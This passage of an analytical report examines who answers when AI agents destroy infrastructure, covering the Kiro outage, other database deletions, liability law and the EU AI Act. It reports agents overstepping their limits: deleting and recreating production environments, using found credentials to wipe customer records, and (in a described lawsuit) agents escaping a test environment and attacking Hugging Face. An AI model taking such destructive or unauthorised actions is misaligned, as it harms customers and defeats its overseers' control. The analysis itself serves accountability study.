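Tomašev and colleagues raise the same concern about delegation chains, where a company might add a human expert "merely to absorb liability". They also point out that people who hand routine work to agents lose practice. When something difficult happens, they are still accountable for the outcome but may no longer have the skill to prevent it. An approver can therefore lose real control without any change to the job description.

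But the closest person sometimes had control. In the DataTalks.Club case, the operator had designed the setup and overruled a warning about it. Premise 3 needs checking each time, and a company that says "user error" should be able to show that the user had the information and power to avoid it.

### The Kiro outage

In February 2026, Amazon said exactly that about one of its own engineers. Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and that it sells and uses internally. The *Financial Times* reported on a December 2025 outage involving Kiro, citing four people familiar with the outage.

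According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS engineers let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December. The agent judged it best to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a system used by customers for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would.

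Several employees told the newspaper about another recent incident, which involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI tool. A senior AWS employee said that in both cases engineers had let the agent solve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied on February 20 with a blog post titled "Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI". The post attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. Amazon said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption and that its computing, storage and database services kept working.

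AWS told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise. AWS afterwards added safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production.

| Point | *Financial Times* account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Someone had misconfigured a role, and the involvement of AI was a coincidence |
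| Size | 13 hours, on a system that customers use | "Brief", and limited to one service in one region |
| Approval | The engineers didn't need the second approval that AWS normally requires | Kiro asks the user first by default |
| Second incident | An AI tool contributed to another outage | No second event affected AWS |

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon doesn't deny in its post that Kiro deleted the environment. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened, but in another part of Amazon, so the remaining disagreement about that event is which business it affected.

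Amazon also hasn't said whether Kiro asked the engineer before deleting the environment, whether someone had turned the prompts off, who set up the role, or what permissions anyone had expected it to have. Gizmodo says Kiro itself usually requires approval by two people, while Amazon mentions only a prompt to the user. Quinn (2026) writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Kiro tore down and replaced the environment through CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, but Amazon's public statements don't confirm this. The *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had circulated an internal post-mortem, which would probably answer most of these questions.

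### Could any tool have caused it?

Amazon's defence is that the same problem "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". The argument seems to be:

1. The outage happened because a role had too many permissions.
2. Any program or person using that role could have caused the same outage.
3. Therefore, the cause was the role and not the AI.

Premise 2 is very likely true. AWS checks a role's permissions in the same way whoever is using it. Ordinary automation can also do more damage than Kiro did. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, and that AWS blamed a bug in its automation software.

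The agent's choice can be a cause of the outage even if the role's broad permissions were also a cause. If the *Financial Times* account is accurate, the outage required a role with broad permissions, an agent that chose to delete the environment, an engineer who let it proceed, and the absence of a second reviewer who would have objected. Because the outage required all four, each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

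A mistake that is possible with any tool can still be more likely with some tools than others. An engineer with the same role could have deleted a live production environment to make a few changes, but most engineers would have hesitated. A company can give its staff very broad permissions without serious trouble partly because they rarely use them. When AWS gave an agent the same permissions as its operator, it could no longer count on that restraint.

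Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This argument would be much stronger with figures comparing how often agents and engineers make destructive mistakes when doing similar work with similar permissions. Neither Amazon nor its critics have published such figures.

The phrase "user error" is harder to defend. The person using a role often isn't the one who configured it, and an individual engineer doesn't decide whether a company requires peer review. Amazon employed the engineer, made and deployed the agent, and provided the infrastructure. Engadget reports that the company had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI tools such as Kiro every week. Quinn accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect a product. Amazon's public account is consistent with a moral crumple zone, but we can't tell whether this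 was one without knowing what the engineer saw and approved.

Amazon's case is stronger on the remedy. A narrower role would have prevented this deletion whether Kiro, a script or a tired engineer attempted it, and a second reviewer might have too. The Decoder finds it awkward that Amazon blamed the user and then added safeguards. The safeguards are consistent with a diagnosis of bad access controls, but they suggest that the error was more the company's than the user's. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't define a "peer" or specify whether peer review covers access by agents. This matters because, if an engineer's access has already passed review and the agent inherits it, there might be nobody reviewing what the agent does with it.

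A similar argument followed in March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site. In a second correction, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", this time pointing to a fault in its own systems, which had let one team's error spread further than it should have. But if the engineer would not have made the change without the advice, the advice was also a cause.

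The team that runs Kiro's servers clearly distinguishes between an agent that investigates and one that acts. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. An agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call read it and decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can put controls on the rest. This design suggests that the team thinks it matters whether a person or an agent makes the changes.

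### How people blame, and behave, when a machine is involved

Chockler and Halpern's formula is a reasonable guide to how people divide responsibility within a group. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that it matches people's judgements qualitatively, though not in exact numbers. In an experiment that Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado published in 2010, participants counted triangles in complicated diagrams alongside three computer players. The version of the game determined whether the group's result depended on everyone's answers combined, the best answer or the worst. Participants changed how they assigned responsibility to suit the version, and the formula predicted their judgements better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

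People seem to blame machines less when a human has also made a mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, from 2020, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about fatal crashes involving cars that a human and a computer controlled together. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or computer. When both did, they blamed the computer less. This supports Elish's concern, because when an approval gate fails, the agent has made a bad proposal and a human has wrongly approved it. However, deleting a server is very different from causing a fatal crash, and engineers may judge their colleagues differently.

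The person who delegates may also benefit. *Hiding Behind Machines*, a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, found that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily when they had delegated a harmful decision to a machine rather than to another person.

Delegating can also change what people are willing to ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues in 2025, describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to do the reporting. When they only had to choose a general goal for the machine, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

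These participants were cheating for small sums, which isn't the same as being careless with a database. But the pattern is worrying for infrastructure, where people often give agents goals instead of rules. A manager who tells an agent to "cut the cloud bill by 30%" can avoid thinking about which backups the agent will delete. If the manager is then accountable only for the wording of the request, managers will take the least personal risk by making their requests as vague as possible.

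### Who should have to answer?

A company that wants to settle this before an incident can assign accountability in several ways:

| Who answers | In the retailer's case | In the Kiro case |
|---|---|---|
| The requester | The engineer who typed the message | The engineer who gave Kiro the task |
| The approver | The platform engineer who read the plan | The same engineer if Kiro asked first, otherwise nobody |
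| A named owner of the agent | Whoever the platform team had appointed | Unknown |
| The deployer | The retailer, through its platform team | AWS |
| Whoever could most cheaply have prevented the harm | The engineer or the platform team | Probably whoever managed the role |

The requester knows the purpose of the task and usually benefits from it. Holding requesters accountable would discourage vague goals, but they often can't see the agent's permissions or its sub-agents.

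The person who approved a change is easy to identify in the records and had a chance to stop it. But if only the approver is held accountable, the other contributors have less reason to be careful, and the approver takes blame that others should share.

A named owner is a person who agrees in advance to explain whatever the agent does. This deals with much of the responsibility gap, because the owner accepts the duty without having to predict each action. It also covers runs that start with an alert instead of a request. The arrangement is fair only if the owner can change the agent's permissions and switch it off. Someone listed as the owner of 300 agents probably can't explain what any of them did. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a span of control from management research, which is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively.

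The deployer sets up the agent and usually has the records and the money. Bovens calls holding an organization to account as a whole corporate accountability, and notes that it lets outsiders demand an explanation without first working out which employee did what. He considers individual accountability, in which each person answers in proportion to their contribution, morally far better. But it requires evidence that outsiders seldom have.

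The last option comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should often fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose the retailer's engineers could prevent mistaken deletions by naming the servers in every request, which takes two minutes each time. The platform team could instead spend a day, or 480 minutes, making the agent check for scheduled jobs. If both precautions work equally well, the team's takes less time overall once engineers have made more than 240 requests. For a single clean-up, the engineer should have named the servers.

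Assigning responsibility to whoever could most easily have prevented the harm gives the right people a reason to act. But this rule is easier to apply after an incident, when everyone knows which precaution would have worked, and the party it identifies may have had no reason to think of that precaution beforehand. If everyone else becomes less careful because one party will be held responsible, the company also loses the protection of several independent checks.

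On balance, customers and other outsiders should be able to go to the deployer, which should assign each agent an owner who can explain what happened. Inside that company, the requester, the approver and the people who managed the credentials should each answer for their own part. If the agent's maker or the infrastructure provider is a separate company, it should answer for the controls that only it could have built.

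### Liability firebreaks

Long chains of delegation make this division harder to maintain. Tomašev and colleagues describe an "accountability vacuum" that can arise when the person who made the request is many steps away from the final action. They think it may be unreasonable to expect a user to audit a sub-agent several levels down. In their proposed market, each party would hold the next one liable under a contract. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and A loses money because of C's work, A would claim from B, and B would claim from C.

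They suggest adding liability firebreaks, which are points set in advance by contract. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, which in effect insures the user, or stop and ask a human for a new transfer of authority. Irreversible tasks would need stricter firebreaks.

In the retailer's chain, a sensible place for a firebreak is just before the main agent acts on the sub-agent's list. Only the platform team or an outside supplier could accept liability on the agent's behalf. A supplier that did so would have a strong reason to check the list carefully or to refuse jobs that involve deletions. If nobody accepted liability, the agent would have to show the engineer the list and wait for a response.

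The second option is in effect an approval gate, with the same risk that a busy person approves without reading. The first is more original, because it makes someone decide before the work starts whether they trust the rest of the chain enough to pay for its mistakes. It would have been useful in the PocketOS case, where the customer and the hosting company argued about fault only after the database was lost. It remains unclear whether a court would enforce such a promise, or whether any supplier would offer one at a price customers would pay.

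### Blameless post-mortems

A firebreak settles who will pay, but people may be less willing to say what went wrong if they expect a bill or a reprimand. Many software companies therefore hold blameless post-mortems, which are reviews that look for the causes of an incident without punishing the people involved. John Allspaw made the case for them in 2012, when he worked at the online marketplace Etsy. He argued that engineers who fear punishment leave out details, and the company then can't fix whatever made the mistake easy to make. Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering also recommends them, and tells reviewers to assume that everyone had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had.

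A blameless review can still meet Bovens's requirement that accountability include the possibility of consequences, because those consequences can be informal and can fall on the organisation. An engineer still has to explain an approval to colleagues who can question it, and the company may have to narrow a role or redesign a prompt. The engineer is protected from punishment for an honest mistake, but a company can reasonably withhold that protection from someone who disabled a safeguard knowing the danger, or who lied about it afterwards.

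The approach fits people better than agents. Removing the threat of punishment won't make an agent more candid, so reviewers need its logs. They also need to examine the company's choice to use the agent, since a review can spare individuals and still avoid embarrassing questions about a product. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that, before the March meeting about Amazon's shopping site, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents and someone deleted the reference. The deletion may have corrected a mistake, as Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI, but readers of the final version would not have known that anyone had raised AI as a factor.

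Amazon reviews its incidents through its Correction of Error process, and says it does so even when customers notice nothing. In a good review of the Kiro outage, reviewers would examine the engineer's mistake and also ask why the role was so broad, why nobody had noticed, and why an agent could use all of its permissions.

AI agents now also use the results of such reviews. Somarouthu writes that years of operating instructions and post-incident notes turned out to be useful background for the agent that investigates Kiro's alarms. If these documents go out of date, an agent may pass on bad advice, as one did from the old wiki, so the agent's owner also needs to know who keeps them correct.

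## Legal liability along the chain

An incident review may lead to a narrower role and a better prompt, but a customer who has lost two years of records will probably want money. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm or to bear a penalty. It is narrower than accountability, because a person can owe an explanation without owing anything else. Liability rules vary between countries, and those below come mostly from California and the European Union, where many of the companies in these chains are based or have customers.

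### Why nobody can sue the agent

A court can order only a legal person to pay, and an AI agent is not one. A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and appear in court. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, written long before current AI agents, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when a program malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user anticipated.

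Lawmakers could make AI agents themselves liable. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the idea never became law. The main objection is that if the retailer's agent were liable in its own right, the retailer could give it dangerous work but no money to pay victims. To protect victims, someone, usually the deployer, would have to supply the agent with money or insurance, so it is simpler to make the deployer liable.

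In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave them wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

### Contract

Most parties in a chain have a contract with the party next to them, and its terms often determine how much anyone can recover. AWS's standard customer agreement has long made customers responsible for "all activities that occur under your account", whether or not the customer authorised them, unless AWS's breach was the cause. It also makes customers responsible for backups, excludes liability for lost profits, and limits most other claims to what the customer paid for the relevant service over the previous 12 months.

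Under terms like these, it hardly matters whether a person, a script or an agent sent a deletion request, because it came from the customer's account. This is so even if the customer can prove that an agent was using an engineer's login.

AI companies limit their liability in similar ways. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users capped its liability at the greater of $100 or 12 months' fees. An agent may accept such terms itself. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person has reviewed it.

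There is a reasonable case for these caps. A host charging $20 a month can't tell whether a database holds a hobby project or a hospital's appointments. If it had to insure against the worst case, it would charge the hobbyist for the hospital's risk. The customer knows what the data is worth and can pay for backups. This argument is weaker for precautions that only the host can take, such as delaying permanent deletion.

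Courts don't enforce every cap on damages. Under section 1668 of the California Civil Code, a company can't contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. The state's Supreme Court held in 2025 that this applies to caps as well as complete exemptions. Many courts also refuse to apply a cap to gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from ordinary care.

Delta Air Lines is suing the security company CrowdStrike over a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024. Delta cancelled some 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer expected any award to be in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, without deciding whether CrowdStrike was at fault. No AI agent was involved, but the dispute is a close parallel because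 a supplier's software changed a customer's machines and the loss was far larger than the supplier's fees.

### Negligence

People without a contract can sue for negligence. They have to show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care towards them and didn't, and that this failure caused a kind of loss that courts compensate. In 2025, the California Legislature summarised the state's general rule as making everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill".

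American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose it costs $100 of an engineer's time to switch on deletion protection for a database, and losing the database would cost $500,000. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of an accidental deletion is above 0.02%. Nobody knows the true probability, but with a precaution this cheap, a rough guess is enough.

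The answer also depends on when the harm happened. When Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database in July 2025, a small company could perhaps have argued that it had no reason to expect an agent to do that. That argument is much harder to make after the widely reported deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS.

Even when customers can prove carelessness, courts in the United States and England usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Judges worry about liability without a clear limit, since one outage can cost thousands of businesses money. They make exceptions for some special relationships, but a customer of a customer may not qualify.

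This rule is hard to apply to deleted data because courts have disagreed about whether data is property that someone can damage. If it is, a person who lost data may be able to sue a careless agent vendor or host they never dealt with. Otherwise, they may have only a claim against their own supplier, under a contract that caps liability.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

A deployer might argue that the agent made its own choice and so broke the link between the deployer's conduct and the loss. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence can't argue in defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This rule came from a bill called AB 316 and is section 1714.46 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The final Assembly vote on the bill was 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

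The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". Although a deployer can't plead that the agent did it, it can argue that no careful company would have expected the agent to do it. Much of the evidence for the two arguments will be the same, but the permitted one is about the deployer's own conduct, so the court can examine which credentials the agent had and what its makers had warned about.

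An agent isn't a person or entity, so a jury should not be able to assign it 40% of the fault and leave the victim uncompensated for that share. The jury could assign that 40% to the agent's vendor. The ban covers only parties that developed, modified or used the AI, so an infrastructure provider that merely accepted a deletion request can still argue that the customer's agent caused the loss.

Ordinary automation probably falls outside the ban too. The definition in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, which describes a language model much better than it describes Terraform. If an agent writes the configuration and Terraform then deletes the servers, the agent still helped cause the deletion, and the ban should apply to the company that used the agent.

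### An employer's liability

A company must pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the company itself was careful. If the retailer's platform engineer carelessly approves a plan and an outside business suffers a loss that the law recognises, the business can claim from the retailer. An engineer in a moral crumple zone may lose a promotion or a job, but will seldom have to contribute to the damages. Section 2802 of California's Labor Code, for example, requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs.

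Suppose instead that everyone at the retailer took reasonable care and the agent still deleted the wrong database. If the agent were an employee, the retailer would be liable for the agent's mistake. But the agent is legally an instrument, so someone suing for negligence has to find a careless person or company behind it, and there may not be one.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that courts judge AI programs by the standard of a reasonable person and hold the people and companies behind them responsible for any shortfall. Victims would then not have to work out who chose which setting. The deployer also profits from the agent's speed and can insure against its errors. But a five-person company that rents an agent can't inspect the model, and might pay for a fault that only the developer could have fixed. The proposal is attractive for customers' claims against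 a deployer if the deployer can then recover its losses from its suppliers, but under present contracts it usually can't recover much.

### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. American courts have hesitated to treat software as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. Even if an agent is a product, American product liability law generally excludes purely financial loss, so it adds little to most claims over a deleted database.

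The European Union has gone further with Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which treats software as a product, including AI and software that customers use over the internet. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A company that makes a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, so a claimant might sue both the agent's vendor and the model's developer.

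The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, and a manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. If a manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep usable records.

But under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for data they don't use for professional purposes. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim, but a car rental company whose bookings are deleted does not. A person who can restore the data from a backup at no cost may not have suffered a loss.

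Businesses in the EU must therefore rely on contracts and on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What the law of agency offers

Agency law doesn't govern software agents directly, but it has long dealt with people who act for others. Actual authority depends on what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted, which helps to settle whether a deletion fell within a request. Apparent authority may matter more between companies. It binds a principal to an unauthorised act if the principal's words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority.

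A credential seems to be a good example. Suppose the retailer tells its agent never to touch production but gives it a token that can delete production servers. The cloud provider, which doesn't know about the private instruction, can argue that by issuing the token, the retailer told outsiders what the agent was allowed to do.

The argument is less convincing when the provider designed the token. PocketOS created its token to manage domains, and Railway apparently offered no token limited to that task. A provider that offers only full-access tokens can't reasonably infer from a customer's use of one that the customer wants to authorize everything it allows. No one at Railway formed a belief about the agent's authority either, because software checked the token and deleted the volume.

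The rule that human agents answer for the subagents they appoint is also useful between companies. If the retailer hires a vendor whose AI agent passes work to another company's agent, it makes sense for the vendor to answer for choosing that company.

The analogy to human agents fails wherever it relies on the agent being able to pay damages. A human agent owes loyalty to the principal and can be sued for exceeding instructions. Someone who falsely claims to act for a principal can be liable to the outsider who believed the claim. An AI agent can't pay in either case, so the principal and the outsider each have one fewer party to recover losses from.

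A company is generally treated as knowing what its human agents learn in the course of their work. It is unclear whether a deployer is likewise treated as knowing what its AI agent has read, such as a note stating that a disk holds customers' records. The answer could decide whether a deletion was reckless or merely careless.

In a 2020 Singapore case, a trading firm's program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after the exchange failed to update its systems and lost its price data. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. To decide whether the trading firm had known of the mistake, the Court of Appeal examined what the firm's programmer knew when he wrote the program. That made sense because the program always responded to the same inputs in the same way. A court would learn much less about an AI agent's commands from what the person who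 set it up knew, because that person hasn't chosen them.

### Tracing one loss through five parties

Suppose a company sells scheduling software to 100 dental clinics. Its engineer asks a coding agent to clean up a test environment. The agent comes from one vendor and runs on another developer's model. It finds a forgotten token and uses it to delete the clinics' records through the hosting provider's API. The backups are lost too. Each clinic loses $40,000 in missed appointments and staff time.

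All the parties are in California, and each contract caps liability at a year's fees. Each clinic pays the company $6,000 a year. The company pays the vendor $2,400 and the provider $30,000.

| Claim | Possible basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic against company | Contract, negligence | The $6,000 cap |
| Clinic against vendor, developer or provider | Negligence | No contract, and a loss that may count as purely financial |
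| Company against vendor | Contract, or misrepresentation if the vendor promised guardrails that didn't work | The $2,400 cap, and terms telling users to supervise the agent |
| Company against provider | Contract | The token was valid, and the cap is $30,000 |
| Company against developer | Negligence, product liability | The vendor chose the agent's tools, and the loss is commercial |
| Vendor against developer | Contract | A cap, and doubt about whether the model or the vendor's software was at fault |

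The clinics' strongest claim is against the company, which promised them a working service and left the token where the agent could find it. In a security paper, Surapani and colleagues define the deployer as the party that "assumes operational responsibility", and a court applying ordinary contract and negligence rules would probably start with the deployer too.

The developer is the hardest party to hold liable. It can point out that it supplied a general-purpose model and that others gave the model a command line and a token. The company would need specific evidence, such as tests showing that the model often searched for credentials and proof that the developer failed to warn the vendor.

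If the clinics' and the company's contract claims succeed in full and no other claim does, the $4 million loss falls as follows:

| Party | Share of the loss | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | $3,400,000 | 85% |
| Company | $567,600 | 14.2% |
| Provider | $30,000 | 0.75% |
| Vendor | $2,400 | 0.06% |
| Developer | $0 | 0% |

The clinics bear most of the loss although they did nothing to cause it. The subscription prices determine how the loss is shared, regardless of who could have prevented the deletion.

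If a clinic proves gross negligence and the court sets the cap aside, the company might owe the full $4 million. It would try to show that the vendor and the provider were also at fault, and for financial losses California lets a successful claimant collect the whole amount from any defendant who shares the fault. The company could therefore owe very little or a great deal, which gives both sides a good reason to settle.

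The clinics could have asked for a higher cap, proof of insurance or a separate backup before signing. A single clinic has little bargaining power, but a hospital group might get all three. The company could also have negotiated a version of the liability firebreaks that Tomašev and colleagues propose, so that the vendor either accepted the cost of irreversible actions or had its agent stop and ask.

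### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

Contract and negligence law mostly take effect after a loss. The EU's AI Act imposes duties beforehand, but its main rules on records and human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems. In the Act, "provider" means the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Here that is the agent's maker, not the infrastructure provider.

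- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it.
- Article 19 requires the maker to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 contains the deployer's duties.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart doesn't prove that oversight took place. It recommends evidence such as a named reviewer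 with the power to decide and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Companies often replace the model inside an agent several times a year, so an agent could soon lose its exemption if a new model counts as a significant change.

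Most infrastructure agents will probably never count as high-risk. In critical digital infrastructure, the category covers AI that serves as a "safety component". Under the July regulation, such a system must be intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems intended solely for automation, convenience or service efficiency don't qualify.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system. Systems that manage trouble tickets or optimise a network are not high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines add that a system is high-risk only if its deployer is an organisation that a government has designated as a "critical entity". The same system could therefore be high-risk at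 one company and not at another.

On this reading, Kiro and the agents at the retailer, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club would all fall outside the category. The test is based on what the maker intends the agent to do, but the damage depends on what the agent's credentials can reach. An agent sold for tidying up servers might hold a token that could shut down a hospital's systems, without any change to its stated purpose. Regulating makers by purpose may be sensible, since they can't know every token a customer will hand over. Deployers know which tokens their agents hold, or could find out, but the Act's test gives them no extra duty on that account.

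Other EU laws partly fill this gap without referring to agents. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the accidental destruction of personal data counts as a data breach, which a company may have to report. Financial firms remain fully responsible under the Digital Operational Resilience Act for meeting their obligations when they buy technology services from others.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

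In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI. It advises companies to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make particular people accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The framework fits infrastructure agents much better than the AI Act's high-risk category does, but it is voluntary, as are the US identity standards that NIST is preparing. The Commission's guidelines are also only an interpretation of the Act, and courts can disagree with them.

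Voluntary guidance can affect a negligence case. If a government body has advised companies for a year to restrict what their agents can delete, a company that never considered doing so will find it harder to show that it took reasonable care. A company that followed the advice has useful evidence of reasonable care, but it can still be found liable.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

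Smalley (2026) describes the allegations in more detail in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI reportedly told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI left out safeguards while experimenting with its models, ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment, misled the public, and obstructed the investigation. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations.

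Foreseeability will depend on how specifically the court describes the event. Hardly anyone could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face in particular. If the court asks instead whether agents might escape a flawed test environment and harm an outsider, the earlier losses of control are strong evidence for the state, provided enough of them happened before July.

OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singles it out over a challenge "that's been identified by every major AI lab". The second point may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but not that the danger was unforeseeable, because OpenAI could expect a danger that every major lab had identified.

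The case may not settle what a careful deployer should foresee. California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, not for negligence. A judge could find that OpenAI misled the public without deciding whether the attack was predictable. OpenAI also developed the model, ran the agents and set their task, so a ruling would give little guidance on how to divide a loss when separate companies fill those roles.

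The state wants an order to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counts violations another way, such as by the number of people who saw a misleading statement. An order changing how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than the penalties under either count.

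A similar case under the EU's AI Act would face a different obstacle. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue over whether a closed test whose agents got out falls under the exclusion or counts as real-world testing.

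The dispute has already created a duty to keep evidence. In August, 15 other state attorneys general directed OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). In American federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it loses them through carelessness, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records before telling a jury to presume they were unfavourable to that party. A deployer that routinely deletes its agents' logs after two weeks may therefore escape that presumption if it had no reason to expect a claim. Once a customer complains, however, it should stop deleting them.

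### No ruling on a deleted database

No court appears to have decided who must pay when an AI agent destroys a company's servers or data. One reason may be that those harmed in the best-known incidents had little to gain by suing. Replit's customer got his data back and was promised a refund. Railway recovered PocketOS's database. Grigorev had deployed the agent, requested the change and approved it himself, so he could have sued only a supplier whose warning he had overruled. Amazon would have been nearly every party to a lawsuit over the Kiro outage.

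Liability caps also discourage claims, since few lawyers will spend a year on a case worth $2,400. Many contracts send disputes to private arbitration, where decisions may never become public and don't bind later courts. The first precedent is more likely to come from a loss too large to settle quietly, or from a victim who never signed a contract with anyone in the chain.
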